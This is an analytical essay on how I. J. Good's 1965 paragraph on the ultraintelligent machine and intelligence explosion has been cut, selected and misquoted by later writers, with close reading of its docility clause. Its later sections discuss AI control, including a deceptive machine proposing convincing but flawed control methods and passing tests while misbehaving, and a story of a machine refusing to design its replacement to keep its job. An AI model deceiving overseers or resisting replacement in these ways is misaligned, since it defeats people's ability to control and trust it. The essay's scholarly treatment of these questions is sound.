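# How I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine has been cut, joined and misdated in quotation

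## Good's 1965 paper and the paragraph people quote

Irving John Good (1916–2009), who published as I. J. Good, was a British mathematician and statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper on machines cleverer than any human being. One paragraph defines such a machine and predicts an "intelligence explosion", Good's term for the runaway process that follows when these machines design still better machines. Writers on artificial intelligence quote that paragraph constantly but seldom in full. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat says they almost always leave out the paper's first sentence, on human survival, and the condition that ends the sentence about the "last invention".

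### The author and the paper

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak, the son of a Polish Jewish watchmaker who had settled in London. Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, gives his date of birth as 9 December 1916. Barrat gives 1915, which does not fit his statement that Good died at ninety-two. Good took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, where he also became a serious chess player. Hugh Alexander, the British chess champion, recruited him to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, because of his chess. For much of the war Good was Turing's chief statistician there.

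He was also a Bayesian, who believed that one should start with an initial probability for a hypothesis and revise it as evidence comes in. Good remarks in the paper that this was still a minority position among statisticians. The title page lists his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Chilton, Berkshire. He left for Virginia in 1967.

Good's paper is mostly about brains, despite having "ultraintelligent machine" in its title, and his biography helps to explain why. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built. According to Barrat, Good came away thinking that neural networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

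Good's paper fills pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, an annual of long survey articles, and grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The section that contains the famous paragraph takes up about four of those 58 pages. The section on recall and information retrieval is eleven pages long, and the one on neural "cell assemblies" is twenty.

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fire as a unit for about half a second, damping down the rest of the cortex while they do. Each assembly corresponds roughly to one conscious thought. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller, more tightly connected groups that stay active after the assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. The subassemblies left over from the last several thoughts help determine which assembly fires next. Good suggests that this is how someone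 like the mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite hundreds of digits of pi, since the traces of the last six digits can determine the next one even though the last digit alone does not.

Recall, on this account, resembles a library search. If *D* is a document or a memory and *W*₁, …, *W*ₘ are the index terms or clues, then

log P(*D* | *W*₁ · … · *W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + I(*D* : *W*₁ · … · *W*ₘ),

where I is the amount of information that the clues jointly provide about *D*. This is Bayes' theorem in another notation. Good's conjecture is that the brain stores such information terms physically, as the subassemblies that two or more assemblies share.

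Good argues that brains work with meanings because this is economical. If people can express any proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored sentences instead of meanings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between sentences for every link between two propositions. Good's figure of a hundred is a pure guess, but he thinks the saving is so large that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to work with meanings.

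A reader who knew only the abstract in Pablo Stafforini's bibliography would think all this was the paper's whole subject. Two of the abstract's six sentences define the ultraintelligent machine and say that it could design better machines. The other four are about the brain, meaning and memory, and none of the six mentions the intelligence explosion.

### From the opening sentence to the brain

Page 31 begins with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The hyphen comes from a line break in the printed volume, which a 1999 web transcription kept. Good spells the word without a hyphen in the title and elsewhere. He does not say there what threatens mankind or how soon the machine must be built.

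Good then says that to design the machine, we need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. The paper therefore offers a theory of the brain. The fifty-odd pages on neurons and probabilities follow from the first sentence. In Good's argument, survival depends on the machine, building the machine requires a design, and the design requires the subassembly theory or something like it.

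The idea of runaway machine intelligence also appears on this page, two pages before the paragraph that made it famous. Good expects the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and adds that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, on principles he declines to guess. He supposes that mankind will probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image". The phrase is a joke, but it suits the opening sentence, because the deus ex machina in a play is the god who arrives by stage machinery to rescue everybody.

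The rest of the introduction is more sober. Good expects the machine to be very expensive and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with instruction resembling that of a child. He promises no blueprint. He makes no apology for speculating, because he thinks the early stages of any endeavour need the most speculation.

### The quoted paragraph, clause by clause

Section 2, on page 33, is titled "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value". Good has already said that the machine will cost a great deal, so he turns to what it would be worth, and the quoted paragraph is the first step of that valuation. The paragraph has five sentences and about 110 words.

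The first sentence defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must do much better at every intellectual activity than the person who is best at it, so a machine that excels only at chess does not qualify.

The second sentence starts with the premise that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". Given the definition, this implies that the machine would be a better designer than any human. Good then says that it "could design even better machines". He doesn't explain this step, but presumably the reasoning is that humans designed the first machine, so a machine that designs better than they do should be able to design one better than itself. Its successor could do the same.

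Good goes on to say that there "would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". His argument does not justify "unquestionably". His definition compares the machine with any one man, but a machine this expensive would be the work of a great many people, and outdoing each of them singly is a weaker feat than outdoing them all together. He also does not show in this paragraph that a better design can always be found, or that each round of improvement would be as large as the one before. Finally, he moves from "could" to "would", although a machine able to design a better machine might not do it. He takes up that last gap in the next paragraph.

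The second sentence ends with a bracketed citation of items 22, 34 and 44 in the reference list, all by Good himself: *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

The next line is the best known: "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". By "need", Good means that people will no longer have to invent things, because the machines will do it better. He does not predict that people will stop inventing or lose the ability to.

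After a comma, the same sentence adds a proviso, the docility clause, which limits the claim to a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Grammatically, the proviso applies only to the "last invention" claim. Good describes the explosion in an earlier sentence and attaches no condition to it, so on his wording a machine that was not docile would still set it off. The clause also leaves it to the machine to supply the method of control.

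In the last two sentences of the paragraph, Good finds it curious "that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. These remarks lead into the next passage, which begins with a science-fiction story.

### What comes after it

In the story, which Good does not name, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This is a comic example of the gap between "could" and "would". Good replies that the difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could improve *itself* by acquiring new equipment. It would then have no successor to fear. This removes that motive for refusing, but Good says that such a machine would improve "gradually", which does not fit the usual sense of "explosion".

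Good then turns to B. V. Bowden, who edited *Faster than Thought*, an early popular book on computers. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, when people can produce new human brains more easily by having children. Good reports that a speaker at a recent engineering conference made a similar point, and concludes that even highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

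Good agrees with Bowden that a machine "capable only of ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build that machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Bowden had compared the price of a mechanical man with the price of a baby, and Good thinks this is the wrong comparison because nobody who could build a mechanical man would stop there. The factor of two is a guess, for which Good gives no calculation. His argument would still hold if the factor were much larger, provided that the extra money bought a machine of enormously greater value.

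To estimate the machine's value, Good starts from the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", his own unit, which is a million times as much, or £10¹⁷ on Carter's figure, because it "will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely". This is the closest he comes to defending the opening sentence, and it appears three pages later, in a half-serious calculation.

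In the same passage he says "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, and he raises the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant. He asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. He expects the machines to create social problems, but thinks they might also solve them, along with those caused by "microbes and men".

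Good doubts that more than a "millikeynes" of funding would be available, and thinks that a very small chance of success would justify spending it. A millikeynes is 10⁻³ keynes and the prize is 10⁶ keynes, so the expected gain exceeds the cost once the probability of success passes 10⁻⁹. This holds only if the value of success is positive, and Good has just said that he is not sure it is.

Good then turns to engineering. He expects that, until the machine exists, people and computers working closely together will do the best intellectual work, and he uses chess as his example. He argues that the machine will probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many components working at once as in the brain, and that it will need a command of ordinary language. Discussing language leads him to meaning and then back to the theory of the brain, which he discusses until the Conclusions on page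 78. There he returns to the "last invention" in a forecast for the twentieth century.

In page order, the parts that bear on the quotations are these:

| Label | Page | Content | Job in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 31 | Human survival depends on building the machine early | Gives the reason for wanting the machine |
| Definition | 33 | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | Sets the standard |
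| Design premise | 33 | Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Brings machine design under the definition |
| Explosion claim | 33 | Machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind | Draws the conclusion from the definition and the design premise |
| Bracketed references | 33 | Items 22, 34 and 44, all by Good | Point to his earlier statements |
| "Last invention" claim | 33 | People need invent nothing further | Says what the explosion would mean for human inventors |
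| Docility clause | 33 | The machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it | Makes the "last invention" claim conditional |
| Science-fiction remarks | 33 | Few people make the point outside fiction, which can deserve attention | Call the point neglected and lead into the story |
| Story of the unwilling machine | 33 | A machine refuses to design its replacement | Raises an objection to the explosion claim, which Good answers |
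| Bowden reply | 33–34 | Twice the cost of a human-level machine might buy ultraintelligence | Answers the charge that the project is pointless |
| Valuation | 34 | A megakeynes, of uncertain sign | Weighs the machine's worth against its cost |
| Concluding forecast | 78 | The machine will more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century | Restates the "last invention" claim with a date |

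### Truncation, selection and joined quotation

People who quote Good alter him in three main ways, and each leaves different traces.

A truncated quotation ends partway through one of Good's sentences. The natural place to cut is the comma before the docility clause, because the words before it already read as a complete sentence. Barrat stops there the first time he quotes the paragraph, but he prints an ellipsis and restores the missing words a few paragraphs later. The page of quotations *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, stops at the same place but ends with a full stop, which hides the omission and makes Good's conditional claim unconditional.

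A selection begins and ends at sentence boundaries and leaves out relevant text on either side. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good from the definition to the end of the docility clause, but leaves out the opening sentence from two pages earlier. The quotation appears in Bookmate's extract of the book. Quotation conventions don't require Bostrom to mark the omission, and readers could not detect it from the quotation alone. Every quotation has to start somewhere, so selection is a fault only where the missing text would change how readers understand the rest.

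Some quotations join sentences from distant pages of Good's paper. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* joins the quoted paragraph to the concluding forecast, which appears forty-five pages later in the paper. Every word in such a quotation can be Good's, but whoever joined the passages chose the sequence, and even an honest ellipsis doesn't show how far apart they were. The organism.earth page includes the opening sentence, the paragraph and the forecast as separate items, so nobody would read them as continuous prose.

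The bracketed references don't fit neatly under any of these terms. Bostrom and the organism.earth page both omit them without marking the cut, even though it falls inside a sentence and the quotation continues after it. Editors often drop citations from a quotation to make it easier to read. The blog post *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces all five sentences with the bracket in place and gives the opening sentence separately above them.

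## Leaving out the opening sentence about human survival

In the opening sentence, Good claims that people need an ultraintelligent machine to survive, and that they need it early. "Depends on" makes the machine a necessary condition for survival, but Good doesn't claim that it would be sufficient. "Early" implies a deadline, but he gives no date.

Someone could agree that mankind will eventually need such a machine and still think that engineers should take two hundred years to build it. To show that the machine is needed, Good would have to identify a danger that would kill everyone and that people could not deal with by themselves. To justify hurrying, he would also have to show that this danger will arrive before a slower project could finish.

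### What support Good gives the claim

Good's best support for the opening sentence is in the valuation on page 34, where he says that the machine will give mankind "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". This is a weaker claim, because mankind might also have a good chance without the machine, and Good does not estimate that chance.

Good also uses survival as a premise here. He values the machine at a megakeynes, a million times Carter's figure for Keynes, because he thinks it would protect mankind. Anyone who doubted that would have no reason to accept the valuation, so the valuation can't be evidence for it. The comparison with Keynes does suggest that the machine would be very useful, but not that mankind needs it to survive, since a world without Keynes would only have been poorer.

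Good's remark that the sign of the machine's value is uncertain is hard to reconcile with his opening sentence. If everyone dies without the machine, building it can do harm on balance only by bringing the end sooner or by causing something worse than extinction. Good may have had something like this in mind, since he mentions that the human race might become redundant. He doesn't explain how people could need the machine to survive and yet be better off without it.

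The passage on social problems gives the claim even less support. Good says that the machines "might" be able to solve the problems they create, along with those due to microbes and men. He presumably means problems like disease and war, which could threaten survival, but even if the machines could solve these, something else might too. He adds that people will fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them, and that these matters seem to him "very real and urgent". "Urgent" is the only word in the passage that matches "early", and it shows how strongly Good felt without giving a reason to hurry.

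A sympathetic reader could build a better argument from the word "indefinitely". Suppose that mankind runs a constant risk *h* of extinction each year. The probability of lasting *t* years is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, however small *h* is. With a risk of one in a thousand a year, mankind has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. To survive indefinitely, people would have to keep reducing the risk, and perhaps only something much cleverer than people could do that. Good doesn't give this argument, and it would not justify "early", because at the same level of risk a fifty-year delay would lower the chance of survival by only about five percentage points.

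Good asserts without argument that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, and on building it soon. He argues only that the machine would be valuable, and he takes the largest part of that value for granted.

### Survival from what?

Good doesn't name the danger, but Barrat twice links it to the Cold War. He first states as fact that Good felt mankind faced problems like the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and that only better thinking could save it. Later he says, more tentatively, that Good "might have been thinking" about the problems of the 1960s, and lists the Soviet threat, the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and America and China's proxy war in Southeast Asia.

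Barrat also draws a parallel with Bletchley Park. Colossus, the codebreaking computer that Good had worked on, helped to defeat one mortal threat, so a cleverer machine might defeat the next. Part of his evidence is a conversation with Golde Holtzman, a statistician and friend of Good's, who told him that the Second World War, the Holocaust and Turing's fate stirred Good's feelings. Holtzman's remark is about Good's feelings in general, and Barrat himself calls the connection with the paper a "link in my mind".

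Good's own words give the general idea some support. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat quotes, Good describes the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War" and suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". His 1962 essay imagined America and Russia building the first two machines, which would link up into one instead of fighting, so he was thinking about the superpowers when he wrote about these machines. But "during the Cold War" may only date the sentence, and Good doesn't say that he meant surviving a nuclear war.

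The details are Barrat's inference. Good does not mention pollution in the passage on social problems, and he does mention microbes, though Barrat leaves disease off his list. Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis. He completed the first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's assassination, which could therefore have influenced only the slight amendments he made by May 1964.

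A nuclear stand-off would also explain "early" much better than "indefinitely", because getting mankind through one crisis would not keep it alive for ever. The Cold War is a reasonable guess about why Good was in a hurry, but it is probably too narrow to explain everything he meant by survival.

### How an accurate quotation loses the sentence

Eight paragraphs and a section heading separate the opening sentence on page 31 from the quoted paragraph on page 33. A writer can therefore quote the paragraph exactly and cite the right page without telling readers that the paper began with a claim about human survival. The writer would have to mention the opening sentence separately, and someone who took the paragraph from another book may never have seen page 31.

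Two catalogue entries for Good's paper have abstracts that cover different parts of it. The abstract in Stafforini's bibliography begins with the definition of the machine and omits the sentence about human survival. Virginia Tech's record of a three-page reprint has an abstract that begins with that sentence and stops at the deus ex machina, before the definition and the intelligence explosion. Someone who read only that abstract would think Good was proposing to save mankind by studying the brain.

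Bostrom quotes the paragraph in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Great expectations". In Bookmate's extract, he introduces it by saying that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Readers learn that Good foresaw an intelligence explosion and attached a condition about control, but not that he wanted people to build the machine early.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) quotes the same sentences, including the docility clause, in the fictional prelude to *Life 3.0*. In the story, the Omega Team, a group inside a company, is secretly building general artificial intelligence. Their system, Prometheus, is far behind people in many areas, but they have made it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. Tegmark explains that they chose this strategy because they had accepted Good's argument, which he gives in the quotation. They launch Prometheus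 at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems, but so much faster that it finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by nightfall they are ready to deploy version 10.0.

For the Omegas, the paragraph is an engineering plan. They know the plan is dangerous, and they keep Prometheus off the internet because they aren't sure how its goals will change as it improves itself. They are also in a hurry, because they believe that if they don't build the machine first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. Good had a different reason for hurrying, which was that he thought mankind needed the machine, whoever built it. The prelude omits his opening sentence, so a reader could easily credit him with the Omegas' motive.

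### From a reason to build to a warning

A simple model of the choice between building the machine and never building it shows the effect of the omission. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is docile, and *p* the probability that mankind survives without it. Suppose, for simplicity, that mankind survives building the machine if and only if the machine is docile. Building it then gives the better chance of survival whenever *q* > *p*.

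Taken literally, the opening sentence puts *p*, the chance that mankind survives without the machine, at zero. Building the machine is then the better choice if there is any chance that it will be docile, and the docility clause is a specification for the engineers to meet. Without the opening sentence, *p* could be anything. A reader who puts it at 95% would want to be more than 95% sure of the machine's docility before anyone switched it on, and would take the same clause as a reason to stop.

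The word "early" adds a claim about timing. Suppose a reader accepts that *p* is zero in the long run, but thinks that engineers learn a little more each year about making machines docile. Waiting a year is worthwhile if *q* grows by a larger proportion than the risk of dying out in that year. If *q* is 50% and that risk is 1%, another year's work would have to raise *q* by just over half a percentage point. Good gives no such figures, but in asking for early construction he implies that a long wait would not be worth the risk. Someone who has seen only the quoted paragraph can't know that he took a position on how long to wait.

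Several writers go straight from the paragraph, or from a summary of it, to the dangers of advanced machines. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the paragraph with its docility clause and then turns to scenarios in which such machines "threaten the survival of humanity". Good had written that human survival depended on building the machine. The paper doesn't misquote him or attribute the scenarios to him, but a reader would naturally suppose that this threat was the worry behind his work.

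*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens its abstract with a summary of Good's argument. A few lines later it states the Singularity Institute's aim, which is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's view of the explosion is darker than Good's and incompatible with wanting the machine early. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he compares people who face the prospect to "small children playing with a bomb".

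Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* introduces the quotation by saying that governments and companies are trying to outdo one another, so their engineers will design ever smarter machines. It then uses Good's paragraph to describe what might happen when the machines start to improve themselves. As in Tegmark's story, people build the machine because of rivalry, and Good's own reason for building it is missing.

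A writer who uses the paragraph as a warning is drawing on a worry that Good really had. He wrote the docility clause, was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and raised the possibility that people would become redundant. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits a 1959 paper of Good's with both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the need for machines to have human-friendly goals. But Good still wanted the machine early, and a reader who sees only the worry will probably guess that he wanted people to wait.

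A quotation can include the opening sentence and still misrepresent Good. The organism.earth page includes it but cuts the docility clause, so Good appears to recommend building the machine quickly and without conditions. This is further from his position than anything in Bostrom or Tegmark.

### When leaving the sentence out is fair

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need the opening sentence, which a defender of the usual quotation could call only a dramatic way to start a paper. He argues from the definition of the machine and the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and neither concerns survival. Even if mankind were safe, a machine that was better than people at design could still design better machines. The opening sentence doesn't need the explosion argument either, since survival might depend on a single ultraintelligent machine even if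 no machine could ever improve on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is fair to leave out the opening sentence when he quotes Good's paragraph at the start of a long study of intelligence explosions. He asks what returns a mind would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent, what the minimal conditions for an explosion are, and whether one would be local or spread across many systems. Good's belief that mankind needed the machine has no bearing on these questions.

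The opening sentence gives Good his reason for wanting to design the machine, and so for the theory of the brain. He relies on survival again three pages later in his valuation of the machine, so the sentence is more than a dramatic opening.

Whether the omission is fair therefore depends on what the writer uses Good for. Bostrom credits him with describing a scenario, and Tegmark needs only the argument that persuaded the Omegas, so neither had to include the sentence, though it would have given a fuller picture of Good. Connolly and her colleagues have a weaker excuse, because they follow the paragraph with the question of human survival, which Good had answered in his first sentence.

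## Ending the quotation before the clause about docility

Good's sentence about the "last invention" is thirty words long, and the docility clause is the last sixteen. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers quotes only the first fourteen in *The Singularity* (2010), an article he wrote in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* partly to bring ideas like Good's to the attention of philosophers and scientists. His block quotation, on the first page, starts at the definition of the machine and ends with "the last invention that man need ever make", followed by a full stop.

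Good has a comma where Chalmers has a full stop. Chalmers uses a block quotation, which has no closing quotation marks, and he prints no ellipsis, so the full stop looks like Good's own. He doesn't mention a condition when he explains the argument in the next paragraph either. The journal's typesetters probably didn't make the cut, because the copy on Chalmers's website ends the quotation in the same place. The 2016 reprint of *The Singularity* does too.

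### Kurzweil's epigraph

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same cut five years earlier, in an epigraph in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the page proofs, stamped 7 July 2005, the quotation is on page 22. It runs from the definition to "need ever make" and ends with a full stop. Good's full name, the title of his paper and the year 1965 appear underneath.

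Two other epigraphs come before Good's. The second is a long passage by Vernor Vinge that ends with "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Good's full sentence also ends with the word "control", so if Kurzweil had printed all of it, his readers would have seen two writers in a row worrying about the same thing. In the shortened version, Good seems not to share Vinge's worry.

Kurzweil takes the Vinge passage from an essay that quotes Good. A version of that essay, *Technological Singularity*, includes the docility clause. Chalmers cites the same essay for a remark by John von Neumann. So both men had probably seen the clause, even if neither went back to Good's paper. This doesn't show that either left it out on purpose.

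Kurzweil gives no reason for stopping where he does. He may have left out the clause because it doesn't suit his picture of the future, in which people merge with their technology until there is "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". Good's clause depends on that distinction, because it is about whether people or the machine will be in charge. Just before the epigraphs, Kurzweil does warn that the Singularity will make it easier to act on "our destructive inclinations", but he means human inclinations, whereas Good was worried about the machine's.

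Kurzweil does give that worry some attention in his eighth chapter, in a passage headed "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI", about four hundred pages after the epigraph. Someone who reads that far will learn that machines might be dangerous, but won't have learned from the epigraph that Good thought so.

### Docile and not docile

Good's sentence and the truncated one differ in only one of the two possible cases:

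| Case | Good's full sentence | Truncated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is docile | People need invent nothing more | People need invent nothing more |
| The machine is not docile | No claim | People need invent nothing more |

Good claimed that people need invent nothing more if the machine is docile enough. Cutting the condition makes the claim stronger. Anyone who accepts the shortened claim must also accept Good's, but someone can accept Good's and reject the shortened one because they doubt that the machine will be docile enough.

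The size of the difference depends on how likely the machine is to be docile. Suppose a reader is certain of Good's conditional and puts the probability of docility at 50%. The reader must then believe there is at least a 50% chance that people will need no more inventions. The chance could be higher, because Good's sentence doesn't rule out that this would also be true if the machine weren't docile. A reader who is certain of the truncated sentence must put the chance at 100%, whatever they think about docility.

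Strictly, "provided that" leaves open what follows if the machine isn't docile. But in ordinary English, someone who says "you can borrow the car, provided that you fill the tank" will be understood to mean that you can't borrow it otherwise. Good may well have meant, in the same way, that a machine that wasn't docile would *not* be the last invention people need.

If the machine refused to help, people would have to go on inventing for themselves, much as they do now. If it worked against them, they would urgently need at least one more invention, a way to stop it. In both cases the truncated sentence is false, but Good's full sentence is still true because the clause about docility excludes those cases.

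People can easily read a third claim into "last invention", that the machine will be the last thing humans make because it will kill them. Neither version of the sentence means this. Good wrote only about what people will need to invent, which is a different matter from whether they will be alive to invent anything.

Barrat uses both meanings. He explains the quotation by saying that after the explosion "man wouldn't have to invent anything else", which is what Good meant. But the title of his book, *Our Final Invention*, with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, clearly suggests the more sinister meaning. Cutting the clause makes this misreading harder to correct. In the full sentence, Good imagines people still alive after the machine arrives and asking it for advice. Without the clause, the sentence doesn't show what happens to them.

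### A machine that supplies its own controls

"Docile" comes from the Latin *docilis*, "easily taught", and in English it can mean willing to be taught or willing to be led. Both senses suit the machine Good had in mind, which would learn much as a child does.

Under the docility clause, the machine must "tell us how to keep it under control", so people would depend on the machine for instructions on controlling it. Barrat points this out when he says that Good doesn't believe people will know how to control the machine, and that the machine "will have to tell us itself". Good's condition would be odd if he expected people to have a method already, though he doesn't say outright that they couldn't work one out on their own.

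The word "enough" makes docility a matter of degree. The machine has to be cooperative enough to explain how people can control it, and presumably to accept that control, but it doesn't have to obey every order. Good assumes that it will know how it can be controlled, which is plausible for a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, as long as a way to control it exists.

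Good had left a problem to the machines before. In his 1962 essay he says that nobody needs to work out how they would communicate with one another, "since the method would itself be suggested by them". That was fairly safe to delegate, because someone could replace a bad method of communication, whereas people might not get a second try if a machine suggested a bad way of controlling itself.

flyingpenguin has a different complaint about the clause, which is that "docile" is the language of domination. The post compares it to the attitude of men who saw educated women as a danger, and to the way America denied education to Black people in order to keep them docile. The comparison has some force if the machine could suffer or have interests of its own, and Good did wonder whether a machine could feel pain. But the rulers in these examples kept people ignorant in order to control them, whereas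 Good wants the machine to know far more than its owners and to share what it knows. His wish to keep it "under control" is more open to the complaint than his choice of "docile". Readers of Chalmers or Kurzweil can't make either criticism, since they see neither phrase.

### The circularity objection

If people ask an ultraintelligent machine how to control it because they aren't sure it is on their side, they have the same reason to doubt its answer. A docile machine would give them a good method, but one that isn't docile might give them a bad method that looked just as good, or one with a flaw that only the machine could find. They can safely rely on what it tells them only if they already know it is docile, and then they have much less need for the answer. It seems that people must have some control over the machine before they can rely on it to tell them how to control it.

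Good was a Bayesian, so it is natural to put the objection in terms of probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is docile before anyone asks it anything. Suppose that a docile machine always proposes a method that people find convincing, and that an undocile one manages to do so with probability *r*. Once people have heard a convincing proposal, the probability that the machine is docile is

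*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

If *q* is 50% and *r* is 10%, this comes to about 91%, and people have learned a great deal from the answer. If *r* is 100%, it comes to 50%, and they have learned nothing. Good defines the machine as one that would far surpass everyone at all intellectual activities, which include writing convincing proposals. So *r* is probably close to 100%, unless people can test the proposal in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds.

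People could sometimes check the machine's answer without trusting it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes some work, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, whether or not the person who supplied them is honest. If the machine could prove in the same way that its method worked, people would not have to trust it. Good's 1962 essay seems to rely on people being able to judge the machines' advice, since he expects the machines to be useful "provided that the suggestions made by the machines were sensible".

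A method of control probably could not be checked so easily. People could test it and see that the machine behaved well, but a deceptive machine would also behave well during the test. They could ask a second machine to assess the first one's method, but this would help only if the second machine was independent. In 1962 Good wanted only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he was afraid that several might come into conflict. He also thought that the first two would probably decide to join together.

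A better reply starts from the word "keep". People can keep a machine under control only if they already control it, so the clause seems to assume that they have some control at the start. On this reading, people use the machine's initial docility to secure its good behaviour later, when it has improved itself or designed a successor. The objection is then less damaging, because initial control is different from lasting control and can help to produce it.

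The reply still doesn't explain the initial control, but Good had written something in a 1959 report that would explain it. Once machines were designing better machines, he wrote, the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". The machine's builders would have to do this before they could rely on anything it told them. A machine that really had this aim would be docile enough to explain how to control it, at least if its builders had got the aim right.

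Together, the two passages make a sensible plan: people first give the machine a good aim, then ask it to help them make sure it keeps that aim. The 1965 clause contains only the second step. Good was briefly stating a condition for his promise, and that condition can be right even if nobody knows how to meet it. The clause would be circular as a complete account of how to control an ultraintelligent machine.

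### In defence of Chalmers

The best case for the cut is that Chalmers was interested in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rather than the clause about docility. He spells out the step that Good left unexplained, which is that a machine better at design than the people who made it can design one more intelligent than itself. If each machine in turn does so, Chalmers says, there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines.

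Docility plays no part in this reasoning and does not appear in Chalmers's formal version of the argument. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He cites Good's reasoning only to support the second.

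Docility could affect whether the explosion happens. A docile machine might be able to design a better one but not do it because people had told it not to. Chalmers allows for this by saying that his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and an order to a docile machine would presumably count as active prevention. He doesn't need the clause here either, because his own condition is broader.

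Chalmers is open about the danger elsewhere in the article. Three pages after the quotation, he lists the risks of an intelligence explosion, including "an end to the human race" and a war between machines, and says that a later part will ask how people can maximise the chances of a good outcome. The whole article explains the problem much more fully than Good's sixteen words about docility do.

Readers of the shortened quotation will not know that Good had seen the problem of control, and it will look as though he left later writers to worry about the consequences of the explosion. The missing clause is a short, early answer to the question that Chalmers goes on to ask, and quoting it would have given him an easy way to introduce that question.

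The defence would also justify cutting the "last invention" claim. Everything Chalmers uses is in the first two sentences, which end at "left far behind". The claim is about what the explosion would mean for human inventors, and he doesn't use it to explain or defend the argument. If he wanted only the argument for an explosion, he could fairly have stopped before the claim and left out its condition too. Since he kept the claim, it is reasonable to ask why he didn't keep the condition as well.

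Kurzweil's readers are worse off in one respect, because an epigraph supports no argument and so no discussion follows that might correct it. For the same reason, perhaps people should not expect it to be complete. When Kurzweil mentions Good again on the next page, he says that the machines would design their next generation "without human intervention". This is a fair summary of the explosion, but it will not lead anyone to suspect that Good hoped people would stay in control.

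One could also say in both writers' defence that Good leaves out the condition when he repeats the claim at the end of his paper. But anyone who had read from the beginning would already have seen it.

### What the style guides allow

The main American style guides disagree about whether a writer has to mark a cut like this one. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many book publishers use, generally advises against putting an ellipsis after the last word of a quotation, even if the original sentence continues. It makes an exception for quotations deliberately left grammatically incomplete. It also lets writers change the final punctuation to suit their own text. By these rules, Chalmers and Kurzweil were entitled to replace Good's comma with a full stop.

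The rules also explain an apparent inconsistency in Kurzweil. On page 10 he quotes von Neumann on "the ever-accelerating progress of technology" and marks an omission with an ellipsis. Chalmers gives the same remark in full, and the missing words are "and changes in the mode of human life, which". Kurzweil thus marks the loss of nine fairly harmless words but not the loss of Good's sixteen-word condition. Chicago requires an ellipsis for the nine words because they came from the middle of a quotation, but not for the condition, which came from the end.

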